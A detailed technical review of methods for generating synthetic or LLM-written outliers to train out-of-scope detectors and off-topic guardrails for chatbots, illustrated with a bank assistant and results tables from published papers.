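A bank that has no outside text can still make training outliers from its supported requests by blending them, corrupting them or pairing them with the wrong categories. These synthetic outliers start out close to the supported requests, where general corpora such as Wikipedia are weakest. But ten categories of banking requests contain very little information about what else customers might ask for.

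### The 2018 comparison with real outliers

Early results were discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues first added noise to in-scope pictures to make outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected other novelties no better than before. They then tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates examples and a second learns to tell them from real ones. They used a design by Kimin Lee and others that trains the GAN alongside the classifier. The GAN learns to generate pictures near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier learns to give them low confidence.

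| In-scope images | Measure | No outliers | GAN outliers | Real outliers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | False alarms at 95% detection | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | False alarms at 95% detection | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The GAN outliers raised the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 by five points, but AUROC rose slightly on both datasets. The outliers therefore probably helped with typical novelties but not with the hardest ones, which determine the false alarm rate at 95% detection.

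For the last column, Hendrycks and colleagues took the network already trained with the GAN and fine-tuned it on real photographs. The column therefore shows what real outliers add, not how they compare directly with generated ones. The GAN was probably unnecessary, though. In the main experiments, which didn't use one, real outliers cut the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 9.5%.

The comparison may also have put the GAN at a disadvantage. Lee's group tuned a separate classifier and GAN for each kind of novel image, using samples of that kind. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and a single network for every test, which is much closer to what an operator would face.

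They left out text and larger photographs because GANs of this type could not generate either reliably. Weaknesses in the generators of the time caused that limit and may also explain some of the poor result on small pictures. But the GAN also learned only from in-scope pictures, while the real outliers came from a pool of 80 million varied pictures. A better generator trained on the same data would make more convincing pictures but would still have no information about objects outside the ten CIFAR-10 categories. The experiment changed both the realism of the outliers and their source of information, so we can't tell how much each mattered.

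### Generators that write sentences

A GAN's generator learns through small adjustments to its output, which words don't allow. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, avoided this problem by having the GAN generate vectors instead of words. An autoencoder learns to compress each supported request into a vector and to reconstruct the request from it. The generator turns random noise into fake vectors, while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The autoencoder's decoder then turns each fake vector into a sentence.

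So far this would only produce more supported requests. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a classifier that learns the categories of the reconstructed requests, and they train the generator to produce sentences that this classifier cannot place in any category. The discriminator makes the outliers sound like customers, and the classifier is supposed to keep them out of scope. The detector trains on the resulting sentences with the loss

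Σ p(y | x′) log p(y | x′)

summed over the categories. This is the negative of the prediction's entropy, and like the uniform loss it reaches its minimum at an even split.

Their motivating example is a phone without Bluetooth whose owner says "Turn on the Bluetooth please". Many supported commands contain "turn on" and "please", so a classifier may accept the request with high confidence. Similarly, the bank's classifier may accept "please order me a new card" because it resembles the supported request "please order me new cheques". A generator trained on the bank's requests might produce "please order me a new fraud", which is nonsense but teaches the detector that the words "please order me" aren't enough to make a request in-scope.

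The generator is much less likely to write about mortgages if no supported request mentions them. Zheng and colleagues partly address this by also training the autoencoder on unlabelled customer messages, which they report made the outliers more effective. The outliers may also be contaminated with messages that the system shouldn't reject. For example, "I need help with my account" fits no single category, so the classifier would accept it as an outlier, but the bank would rather answer it with a question than reject it.

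Zheng and colleagues report significantly better detection than competing methods on two datasets. *OodGAN* (2021) later removed the autoencoder by training the generator with reinforcement learning. The generator chooses words and receives one reward when the text resembles in-scope text and another when the text gets a low probability in every category. This also improved detection, so the technical reason for leaving text out in 2018 no longer applied by 2021.

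### Mixing the features of two requests

A detector doesn't need outliers in the form of sentences, because the final layers of a text classifier only ever receive vectors. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, make outliers directly from those vectors. They take two requests from different categories, encode each with BERT as a vector of 768 numbers, and compute

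h = θ × h₁ + (1 − θ) × h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are the two vectors and θ is a random number between 0 and 1. This is a convex combination, a point on the straight line between the two requests. The classifier has an extra category for novel text, and the mixtures go into it together with open-domain sentences from question-answering data and reviews. Zhan and colleagues regard the mixtures as hard outliers and the open-domain sentences as easy ones. Each training batch has roughly four mixtures and one open-domain sentence for every supported request.

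The bank could mix "how much do I owe on my electricity bill?" with "what interest rate does my savings account pay?" The midpoint between them doesn't correspond to any sentence, but it may lie near "how much interest would I owe on a mortgage?" Mixing therefore imitates novel requests that combine features of supported ones, but not a request for a recipe or a request to close a dead relative's account, whose main features may be missing from both originals.

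But the midpoint may also lie near "how much do I owe, and what does my savings account pay?", which combines two supported requests. Such queries already tend to cause false alarms, and mixing may train the detector to reject them outright. The tests wouldn't detect this because every supported query in them has only one category.

Zhan and colleagues kept 25%, 50% or 75% of CLINC150's categories in scope and tested on queries from the remaining categories plus the 1,200 out-of-scope queries. In the 25% version, about 80% of the test queries are novel, so a program that rejected every query would be about 80% accurate. Their headline accuracy of 88.4% is only about 8 points higher. Macro F1 is harder to inflate this way because it averages F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over all categories, counting novel text as one of them.

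| Training outliers | 25% in scope | 50% in scope | 75% in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a separate outlier detector | 67.7% | 82.9% | 89.0% |
| Open-domain sentences | 45.1% | 63.2% | 79.4% |
| Mixtures | 71.2% | 82.6% | 86.9% |
| Both | 80.7% | 86.7% | 89.4% |

(The separate detector in the first row is the local outlier factor, a standard method that flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours.)

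Mixtures helped much more than open-domain sentences, as Zhan and colleagues emphasise. But with 75% of the categories in scope, mixtures alone did worse than the method without training outliers, and the full combination beat that method by only 0.4 points. Training outliers helped most when few categories were in scope, as is the case for the bank, so the 13-point gain in the first column is encouraging.

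The two kinds of outlier work better together, possibly because they cover different regions. However many mixtures the bank makes, they fill only the space between its categories, and a maths exercise may lie in a direction that no mixture covers. Open-domain sentences cover some of the directions that mixtures miss.

The method also improved results on Banking77, a collection of customer banking queries in 77 categories. Macro F1 rose from 58.3% to 69.9% when a quarter of the categories were in scope, and from 84.3% to 87.0% when three quarters were. In the second setting, F1 on novel queries rose only from 56.9% to 60.7%, so queries from the withheld categories remained hard to detect.

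Using too many mixtures can hurt performance. On Banking77 with 75% of categories in scope, Zhan and colleagues got similar results over a wide range of mixture counts, but significantly worse results with 5,000 mixtures per batch instead of the usual 400. They suspect that some mixtures fall inside a supported category. This seems almost certain, because when θ is drawn uniformly, one mixture in ten takes at least 95% of its vector from a single request. Zhan and colleagues welcome such mixtures as "harder" outliers that sharpen the boundary, and they may be right when there are few of them. A bank could test this by restricting θ to the range from 0.2 to 0.8.

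Later comparisons make the method look less necessary. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) and *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) list results from a shared test platform, where Zhan and colleagues' method did worse than DA-ADB, which learns a boundary around each supported category without using training outliers. With 75% of the categories in scope, DA-ADB's F1 on novel queries was 86.0% on CLINC150 and 69.4% on Banking77, compared with 79.6% and 59.9% for Zhan and colleagues' method.

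*DROID* itself combines the same kind of mixtures with two sentence encoders and reports much higher figures, 92.5% and 91.2%, but these may not be evidence for mixing. The paper describes the withheld categories as unknown until the test, but its data summary also counts 11,200 CLINC150 queries from those categories as novel training examples. Zawbaa and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the system, state that "unselected intents" served as out-of-scope examples. If the detector did train on those queries, it saw the same kinds of request that it later had to detect, which wouldn't be possible for requests that a bank hasn't anticipated.

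### Removing the words that carry the request

The simplest way to turn a supported request into an outlier is to remove the words that make it supported. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, delete keywords or replace them with random strings, then label the result out of scope. "I want to change my PIN" becomes "I want to change my" or "I want to change my qzvtr". The altered sentence keeps the pattern of a supported request, so the detector can't rely on that pattern to recognise supported requests.

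This should help with novel requests that put a new object into a familiar frame, such as "I want to change my address". It does not help with unsupported requests that contain a supported keyword. "What rate would I pay on a 30-year mortgage?" contains "rate", and a detector trained this way may accept it more readily than before. The detector has learned that a request needs a keyword to be in scope, but none of its training outliers contained one.

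Arora, Jain and Merugu tested keyword alteration on six datasets from shopping assistants and other real services. They avoided CLINC150 and Banking77 because the queries in them don't come from deployed systems. Their detector was a sentence encoder with a classifier on top. Averaged over the six datasets, keyword alteration raised the share of novel messages it caught from 37.8% to 48.9% and its overall F1 from 60.0% to 65.8%.

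The effect varied widely around the average. Adding the altered sentences raised the share of novel messages caught from 29.3% to 59.2% on messages to a seller of fitness supplements, but lowered it from 79.8% to 66.5% on messages to a gaming company. On questions from a shopping forum, the detector caught none of the 56 novel messages with or without the altered sentences. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters chose each model's settings using the same messages they used to score it.

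Deleting words can also cause contamination. "Report a fraudulent charge on my card" without "fraudulent" is still a message the bank would want to handle. Random strings look like typing errors, so a detector that learns to reject "qzvtr" may also reject a customer who types "chnage my pni".

Kim and colleagues instead create outliers by masking the informative words in an in-scope sentence one after another. The resulting outliers have internal representations that stay close to those of supported requests. For example, the bank could mask "electricity bill" in "when is my electricity bill due?", leaving only "when is my" and "due". Training on such outliers should discourage confident guesses like the one Zhang and colleagues observed on the masked water-bill query.

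Masking has the same limitation as deletion because it removes supported keywords but never adds unsupported ones. It also raised AUROC on CLINC150 by less than a point in the earlier results.

### Growing a few real outliers into many

Chen and Yu (2021) argue in *GOLD* that outliers should not be built by altering in-scope text, because novel text comes from a different distribution. Their method starts with a small set of real out-of-scope examples, equal to 1% of the in-scope training data. For a dataset with 22,051 in-scope examples, someone must find and label about 220 out-of-scope conversations.

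For each of these seed examples, the program searches an outside collection for sentences with similar embeddings. It then copies the seed conversation and replaces one of the user's messages with one of those sentences, leaving the assistant's replies unchanged. Three existing novelty detectors classify each new conversation, and the program keeps it as an outlier if at least two of them classify it as out of scope.

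If one of the bank's seeds is "can I get a mortgage with you?", the search might find "how do people get a mortgage with bad credit?" in a collection of forum questions. Mixing and masking could hardly have supplied the word "mortgage". Swapping a message in a longer conversation can produce a different kind of novelty, a reply that makes no sense in context. If the assistant has just asked which card the customer lost, "will it rain that day?" is out of place regardless of which services the bank offers.

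If each example is a single message, however, replacing the customer's message replaces the whole example. The method then amounts to searching existing text for messages similar to known outliers, so the detector should improve most on requests that resemble the seeds. The method does not help it detect kinds of requests missing from the seeds.

The vote helps prevent contamination, but it also tends to discard near-scope outliers that the existing detectors miss, because a new conversation is kept only if most of those detectors classify it as novel. Chen and Yu deliberately use text far from what the model has seen, and they found this choice important. Zheng and colleagues wanted outliers that resemble supported requests, arguing that these are harder to detect and more useful for training. The two approaches may suit different tests, since Ye and colleagues found on images that near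 and far outliers helped with different kinds of novelty.

Chen and Yu report relative gains of 49% to 52% over the median of seven baselines on three dialogue datasets. (CLINC150's out-of-scope queries appear only as one of the outside collections.) The baselines typically use some out-of-scope text to choose settings, but they didn't train on the seed examples. Part of the gain may therefore come from the roughly 220 real outliers rather than from the sentences the program added.

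### Pairing a request with the wrong list

All these methods try to show a detector what novel text looks like. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for this by changing the list of supported categories instead of the text.

In their system, a small classifier handles each message first. If a separate score indicates that the classifier's answer is uncertain, the system passes the message to a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, with descriptions of the classifier's three most likely categories. The language model either picks one of the three or labels the message out of scope.

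To prepare the language model for this task, Zaera and colleagues fine-tune it on five supported messages per category. Each message appears twice, once with the classifier's top three categories and the correct category as the answer, and once with three randomly drawn wrong categories and "out of scope" as the answer. For example, the answer for "I need to change my PIN" is "change a PIN" when the list is "change a PIN, unblock an account, report fraud", and "out of scope" when the list is "order cheques, interest rates, routing numbers".

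Because the same message has both answers in training, a model that ignored the list could only guess whether the message is in scope. The model has to compare the message with the listed categories, so it learns to treat a message as out of scope when none of them fits. An ordinary detector learns a region of text to reject, and that region stays the same when the bank starts to sell mortgages. A model that has learned to compare could accept mortgage questions as soon as the bank adds a mortgage category to the classifier and its description to the list.

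There is some evidence that this skill transfers. Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned the model with category descriptions from the fitness supplement seller, then tested it on messages to a mattress company and the gaming company. The model did about as well as when they used each company's own descriptions.

When every message in the researchers' own data went to the language model, fine-tuning raised the share of novel messages caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. Accuracy on supported messages also rose, from 76.8% to 85.6%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the rejections were still false alarms. On the three public datasets, accuracy on supported messages fell by 0.2, 6.3 and 5.2 points. Zaera and colleagues did not test the system on CLINC150 or Banking77. Their comparison with an untuned model also doesn't show how much of the effect came from training on the wrong lists and how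 much from ordinary training on correct ones.

The wrong lists are also easier to reject than the lists the system receives in use. A mortgage question would arrive with the closest categories the classifier can find, probably including interest rates. To learn to reject such lists, the model needs training lists that include a category similar to the right one but leave out the right one itself. At the bank, a random list of three wrong categories includes any particular similar category a third of the time. With the 42 categories in the researchers' own data, this falls to about 7%. The model might even learn to distinguish random lists from the classifier's more coherent ones, and then accept messages too readily whenever the list looks coherent. Taking the classifier's top guesses and removing the correct one would give harder training lists and prevent the model from relying on coherence.

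In use, "none of the listed categories fits" refers only to the classifier's top three categories, not to everything the bank supports. If a customer reports fraud in slang and the classifier leaves fraud out of its top three, the language model should answer "out of scope", so the bank gets a false alarm even though the model followed its instructions. The system can also miss novel messages before the language model sees them. In the setting that used the language model least, the system passed it only about 70% of the novel messages sent to the seller of fitness supplements, and the classifier put the rest into supported categories.

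## Prompting language models to write outliers

A large language model can write about mortgages even if no supported request mentions them, because its training text covers banks in general. How much the operator puts in the prompt affects both what the model writes and what a good test result means. If the prompt lists only the bank's own services, the model has to generate other requests customers might make. If the operator prompts for mortgage questions, a detector trained on the output should do well on a test made of mortgage questions.

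| What the prompt reveals | A prompt for the bank's assistant |
|---|---|
| Names of the supported categories | "Continue this list of banking requests: unblock an account, interest rates, order cheques, change a PIN, report fraud" |
| Examples of supported requests | "Write more messages like these: 'what's my routing number?', 'i think someone has my card details', 'need to change my pin'" |
| A description of the system | "An assistant answers questions about accounts, cards and bills at a small bank. Write ten messages it should handle and ten it should not." |
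| The kind of novel text in the test | "Write ten questions that a customer might ask about getting a mortgage." |

A method can combine several of these, and most do.

### Inventing categories, then examples

In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) prompted a language model first with category names and then with in-scope examples. They wanted outliers that look like in-scope text but belong to a new category. Wikipedia sentences don't look like in-scope text, and Xu et al. argue that edited or recombined in-scope examples don't belong to a new category.

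The first step produces new category names. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3, then the largest model available to them, a short instruction such as "Generate a diverse list of news genres", followed by the known categories as the start of a list for it to continue. They ran this five times and merged the results, because a single continuation tended to stay within one narrow area. Then they used an online thesaurus to remove synonyms of the known categories. This removed about a fifth of the proposed emotions and question types but only 2% of the proposed news genres. It would probably remove few synonyms for the bank, since thesauruses don't list phrases like "reset my passcode" as synonyms of "change a PIN".

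The researchers also deleted the name of the withheld category whenever GPT-3 generated it, in case its training data included the dataset. An operator would want to keep a correct name, so the results may slightly understate what the method can do. Deleting the name did not always remove the idea, since the list still contained "despair" and "disappointment" when the withheld emotion was sadness.

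In the second step, a smaller open model, GPT-J, writes the outliers. Its prompt contains one labelled real example from each known category, followed by one of the invented labels with no text. For the bank, the prompt might contain a real fraud report labelled "report fraud" and a real cheque order labelled "order cheques", and end with the label "foreign currency". The real messages show GPT-J how customers write, and the invented label is meant to make the new message out of scope. Xu and colleagues generated 100,000 outliers for each experiment.

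### A loss that asks only for an ordering

Generated outliers are sometimes in-scope text after all. (When Xu and colleagues checked a sample of their generated news by hand, only 41% of it came from a new category.) The uniform loss would train the classifier toward an even split on every one of these mistakes. They replaced it with a penalty that applies only when an outlier gets more confidence than an in-scope text:

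λ × mean of max(0, c(x′) − c(x))

Here c is the maximum softmax probability, and the mean is over pairs of one outlier x′ and one in-scope text x. The classifier's ordinary loss is unchanged. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1 and used 40 texts of each kind per training step, which gives 1,600 pairs.

Suppose a bank classifier with four categories gives a supported request a confidence of 0.90. An outlier with a confidence of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the sum for that pair, and one with 0.70 adds nothing. The uniform loss would keep lowering the second outlier's confidence until it reached 0.25. If that outlier is really a badly labelled PIN request, the ranking loss does much less harm, because it only requires the request to score no higher than other supported requests. (The margin that Tamang and colleagues later used on images is a stricter version of the same idea.)

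The difference was large on TREC, the collection of short questions. A classifier trained without outliers labelled 96.6% of in-scope questions correctly. With generated outliers, accuracy fell to 71.3% under the uniform loss but only to 96.4% under the ranking loss. TREC had only about 2,800 training questions, so the 100,000 outliers could far outweigh them. On the other three datasets, the uniform loss reduced accuracy by 0.6 points on average.

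The ranking loss protects against mistakes in the outliers but performs worse when there are none. When Xu and colleagues trained on real examples of the withheld categories, which contain no such mistakes, the average AUROC was 96.7% with the uniform loss and 88.0% with the ranking loss. An operator who has checked the outliers by hand should therefore probably use the uniform loss.

### What the generated outliers added

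Xu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and withheld different categories in each of 14 splits. Besides TREC, they used AG News, which has four news genres; a set of tweets labelled by emotion; and TACRED, in which each sentence states a relation between two marked entities, such as a person and an employer. All the novel text is near-scope, because it comes from the same source as the in-scope text. The classifier was a small BERT model, and the novelty score was the negative of the maximum softmax probability. The results in the table are AUROCs, obtained with the ranking loss unless another loss is listed.

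| Training outliers | TREC | AG News | Emotion | TACRED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 76.4% | 85.0% | 46.3% | 71.1% |
| Wikipedia text | 81.0% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 45.2% | 73.7% |
| Generated from an instruction alone | 84.8% | 78.8% | 90.7% | 44.2% | 74.6% |
| Generated from in-scope examples, no new names | 88.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% | 49.7% | 77.9% |
| Generated from examples and invented names | 90.8% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 50.9% | 79.4% |
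| Same outliers, uniform loss | 74.2% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 53.5% | 76.0% |
| Generated from the withheld names | 92.0% | 84.9% | 94.2% | 51.2% | 80.6% |
| Real text from the withheld categories | 98.3% | 91.7% | 98.8% | 63.1% | 88.0% |

(The paper prints an average of 74.1% for Wikipedia text, but its four results average 73.7%.)

The full method gained 8.3 points over training without outliers and 5.5 over the best earlier method, an ensemble of classifiers. It also gained almost 6 points over training with Wikipedia text as the outliers. This is direct evidence that, for text, outliers close to scope are better for detecting near-scope novelties.

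Most of the improvement over a bare instruction came from showing the model in-scope examples, which added 3.3 points. Having GPT-3 invent category names added another 1.5. Replacing the invented names with the true names of the withheld categories added only 1.2 more, so GPT-3's guesses were nearly as useful as the true names. Real text from those categories still did 7.4 points better than generated text. GPT-J may have caused much of this gap by straying from the label it was supposed to write about, and a stronger model might do better.

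The method failed on TACRED. Xu and colleagues kept only generated outliers with exactly one marked subject and one marked object, discarding about 90% of them, and detection was still close to guessing. They suspect that the classifier learned to associate certain pairs of entity types with a single relation. Training on real outliers with the uniform loss reached 89.0% on the same data, so the task itself was feasible.

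They also report accuracy averaged over every share of inputs the classifier might answer, which an operator may find more useful than AUROC. The classifier answers the inputs it is most confident about first, and any answer to a novel input counts as wrong. This average, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, rose from 89.3% without outliers to 92.3% with the full method. But a larger classifier, RoBERTa-large, improved on BERT by 2.8 points without any outliers, and the outliers helped larger classifiers less. The 2022 gain may therefore overstate what a bank would get by adding generated outliers to a strong modern classifier.

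The method does not need much computing power. Detectors trained with outliers from generators of 125 million to 6 billion parameters all did better than detectors trained without outliers, although bigger generators usually helped more. A thousand outliers were enough for some improvement on every dataset. When GPT-J also proposed the category names, the average AUROC fell by less than a point, to 78.7%.

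For images, category names can serve as outliers without any examples. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model for categories that look like the known ones, such as three that resemble a horse. They gave both sets of names to CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. A picture's score is its highest probability among the known names minus a quarter of its highest probability among the generated ones. The method needs no training. When accepting 95% of in-scope images, it missed 0.21% of novel images that were far from scope, against 0.69% for the best comparable score that used only the known names. Cao and colleagues wrote different prompts for distant, similar and very similar novelties, so the operator needs some idea of which to expect.

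### Describing the assistant

An assistant whose scope is set by written instructions may need a filter before it has any users. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built such a filter. It reads the assistant's instructions together with a user's message and estimates the probability that the message is off topic.

GPT-4o wrote all the training data. It generated instructions for many different assistants, then wrote on-topic and off-topic messages for each. In the prompt, Chua and colleagues described edge cases, such as very short messages and messages in other languages, and inserted random words to make the output more varied. They obtained over two million pairs of instructions and messages, half of them off topic, and used a small fraction in their main experiments.

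Like Zaera and colleagues' model, this filter compares a message with a statement of what is in scope, so the bank could in principle edit the instructions without changing the filter. But Zaera and colleagues trained their model on each message with both labels, and Chua and colleagues' procedure doesn't guarantee this. A filter might therefore learn that requests for Python programs are usually off topic, regardless of the instructions.

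The better of their two designs, a small RoBERTa model that reads the instructions and the message as one text, had a precision and recall of 0.99 on 17,201 held-out pairs. The other design, which encodes the two separately before comparing them, had the same precision but a recall of 0.95. GPT-4o Mini, asked to judge each pair without any training for the task, had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.95. The trained filters are much smaller and take about 0.03 seconds per pair on an older graphics card, which matters if every message has to pass through one.

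The precision of 0.99 would fall on the bank's traffic, because half of the test pairs were off topic. The figures imply a false alarm rate of about 1%. With 10,000 supported messages and 200 novel ones a day, the filter would catch 198 novel messages and wrongly reject about 100 supported ones, so about a third of its rejections would be wrong.

That calculation also assumes that real messages resemble GPT-4o's, because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. Chua and colleagues partly addressed this by testing on pairs from other generators. On almost 30,000 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, recall was 0.94 for the joint design and 0.90 for the separate one. This suggests the filters did not depend entirely on GPT-4o's phrasing, but another language model may still write off-topic messages similar to GPT-4o's.

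They also tested whether the filters would reject harmful requests, which are off topic for most assistants. They paired each request from three collections with randomly chosen instructions.

| Collection | Caught by the joint design | Caught by the separate design |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83% | 99% |
| TrustLLM | 78% | 97% |
| Harmful prompts specific to Singapore | 74% | 86% |

The joint design did better than the separate design on generated pairs but worse on all three collections, so scores on generated text were a poor predictor of which filter would catch more of these harmful requests. The separate design may have just rejected more messages of every kind. We can't tell from these collections because almost all the requests in them are harmful. Random pairing also makes most of the requests far-from-scope. A request for bomb-making instructions sent to a healthcare assistant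 is much easier to detect than a mortgage question sent to a bank that sells no mortgages.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where two of the three authors worked, has used the filter internally since September 2024, typically with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues recommend labelling some real messages after launch and retraining the filter on them. They also note that the method makes little sense for an assistant whose instructions allow it to chat about anything.

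### A filter tested on real messages

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, tested generated outliers on real messages to a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They had 250 on-topic messages from real users but no off-topic examples for training. So they gave a language model a description of the permitted topics and a sample of the real messages, and had it write off-topic messages either from scratch or by altering real ones. For example, it could turn "how do I order cheques?" into "how do I order flowers?"

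Their method improves the prompt over several rounds. A second language model receives one real message and one generated message, guesses which is real and gives its reasons. A third model summarises the reasons and rewrites the first model's prompt to remove features that revealed which messages were generated and strengthen those that caused wrong guesses. The rounds stop at a fixed limit or when further rewriting no longer seems useful. This resembles a GAN, but the feedback is written comments instead of numerical adjustments.

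The purpose is to make generated messages look like real ones, so that the filter cannot rely on style. However, all the real messages are on topic and all the generated ones are off topic, so the second model could also tell them apart by topic. If the first model learned to hide this difference, it would write on-topic messages and contaminate the outliers. Lakara and colleagues therefore instruct the second model to judge only language and coherence. They keep its prompt fixed because, when they let the program rewrite it, the prompt drifted toward separating harmless messages from harmful ones.

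They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on the 250 real messages and 250 generated ones. The test contained 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic messages, all real and labelled by people. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for these two kinds of message.

| Filter | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained on outliers from the full procedure | 76% | 0.66 |
| Filter trained on outliers from a single prompt | 73% | 0.45 |
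| GPT-5.2 with written instructions, no training | 72% | 0.45 |
| Gemma with no training | 77% | 0.44 |

A filter that accepted every message would have an accuracy of 77% and a macro F1 of about 0.44, the same as the untrained Gemma. Judging from its scores, the trained Gemma caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic messages and wrongly rejected about 24 of the 154 on-topic ones. The filter trained on outliers from a single prompt caught only about two off-topic messages, as did GPT-5.2.

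The full procedure clearly helped, but the resulting filter still missed half of the off-topic messages. The test included only 46 of these, so the true share could easily be 14 points higher or lower. A different threshold might also have improved some of the weaker filters, and Lakara and colleagues report no AUROC that would settle this. GPT-5.2 did surprisingly poorly for such a capable model. To avoid favouring either side, Lakara and colleagues used instructions written by another language model, and these may not have described the boundary that the human labellers had in mind.

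Repeated rewriting helped a second filter less, raising its macro F1 from 0.86 to 0.92. This filter detects attempts to override the instructions of a search tool for financial reports. *Backprompting* (2025) also focuses on producing data that resembles a deployed system's traffic, and uses it to train filters for health advice.

### Asking for the kind of text in the test

Abbas and colleagues achieved the lowest error rates with target-informed generation, in which prompts ask for the kind of text that later appears in the test. They used Llama 3 70B Instruct to write outliers for two classifiers. One labels news-website comments from the Civil Comments collection as toxic or not. The other labels a chatbot's answers as harmful or not, using questions and answers from the non-violent unethical behaviour category of the BeaverTails collection.

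The language model writes far-from-scope outliers in two stages. For maths, it is first prompted for ten problems of varied topics and difficulty. It is then shown five such problems and prompted for five new ones with worked solutions. Programming problems come from a similar pair of prompts. Using generated examples instead of real ones is meant to make the output more varied without outside data.

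Near-scope outliers need only one stage, because in-scope text can provide the examples. To generate film reviews, Abbas and colleagues show the model real comments from Civil Comments and prompt it to write a positive review for each comment labelled non-toxic and a negative review for each one labelled toxic. They then filter all the output, removing texts that are malformed, repetitive, poor-quality, or much too long or short.

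Their main detector is Llama-2 13B with three possible labels: acceptable, unacceptable and out of scope. They fine-tuned it on about 6,000 texts with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. For comparison, they trained the same kind of detector on real outliers from the collection used in the test. They also applied four existing novelty scores to an ordinary two-label classifier trained without outliers. The table shows the share of novel text missed when the detector accepts 95% of in-scope text.

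| In scope | Novel text | Best of four scores, no outliers | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | School maths (GSM8K) | 96.36% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | Programming problems (MBPP) | 80.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.89% | 10.16% | 0.055% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen | 83.83% | 12.66% | 4.79% |
| BeaverTails | School maths | 24.49% | 0% | 0.23% |
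| BeaverTails | Programming problems | 34.60% | 0% | 0% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content; drugs and weapons | 89.71% | 55.78% | 22.00% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination; hate speech | 91.67% | 66.38% | 50.56% |

Detectors trained on generated outliers matched those trained on real ones on maths and code. The 0.23% is three of 1,319 problems, so it is no real advantage for generated text. On all four near-scope tests, generated outliers were clearly worse than real ones, though still much better than no outliers. BeaverTails gives each question a main category, but the categories overlap, which may explain why even detectors trained on real outliers missed half of the discrimination and hate speech.

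Near-scope outliers could also lower accuracy on the original task. On the BeaverTails split with sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on in-scope text fell from 83.54% without outliers to 68.91% with generated ones and 73.52% with real ones. Abbas and colleagues attribute the drop to how similar the in-scope and novel text were. On the other BeaverTails tests, the detector trained on generated outliers was about 80% to 82% accurate, and with Civil Comments in scope it stayed within three points of the original 92.04%.

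A separate detector avoids this damage. In one experiment, Abbas and colleagues trained a copy of the classifier only to decide whether text was in scope and left the original to assign labels, so the original's accuracy could not change. Misses were 0% on maths, 8.13% on film reviews and 14.47% on ToxiGen, about the same as for the three-label detector. They did not report results with this design for the BeaverTails split where the damage was worst.

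They also replaced the 70-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The detector still missed no maths problems, but misses rose from 10.16% to 13.62% on film reviews and from 12.66% to 18.82% on ToxiGen. A bigger generator therefore seems to help when the outliers have to capture a subtle difference.

Some of the remaining errors on ToxiGen are harmless. The three-label detector accepted 145 ToxiGen statements, but it correctly labeled 111 of them as toxic or non-toxic.

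In a further test, they rejected the 20% of messages that looked most novel and measured how often the classifier was wrong about the rest. With Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the detector trained on generated outliers removed 60% of the novel text, compared with 34% for one of the existing scores, and left fewer errors. On the two near-scope BeaverTails tests, maximum softmax probability removed less of the novel text but left slightly fewer errors overall. It also removed in-scope messages that the classifier was likely to label wrongly, which a pure novelty detector isn't designed to do.

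The same approach worked on a reward model, which scores chatbot answers during training. The model performed well on ordinary chat and poorly on reasoning tasks. Abbas and colleagues left it unchanged and added a single layer to recognise the reasoning tasks. This layer was correct 94.80% of the time when trained on generated outliers and 95.20% when trained on real ones.

### Imitating a known target

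Abbas and colleagues present their method as a way to train detectors without access to the novel text. They did not train on examples from the test collections, but their published prompts contain a great deal of information about those collections. One prompt specifies film reviews, and the prompts for the BeaverTails tests name the withheld categories. The programming prompt specifies problems that beginners can solve, on programming fundamentals and the standard library, which is almost a description of MBPP. The maths prompt requires the final answer to follow the marker "####", as in GSM8K.

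When BeaverTails is in scope, the detector reads each question together with its answer, so it could reject every maths problem just by looking for that marker. There is no evidence that it did. But a perfect score on GSM8K is mainly evidence that Llama 3 can imitate GSM8K, and much weaker evidence that the detector would catch kinds of text nobody had thought to ask Llama 3 for.

This also makes the comparison with the four existing scores uneven, since none of them had information about the novel text. A fairer baseline is the same detector trained on a general corpus, such as Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues made that comparison, and the advantage of generated outliers was about 6 points of AUROC, far less than the gaps in the table above.

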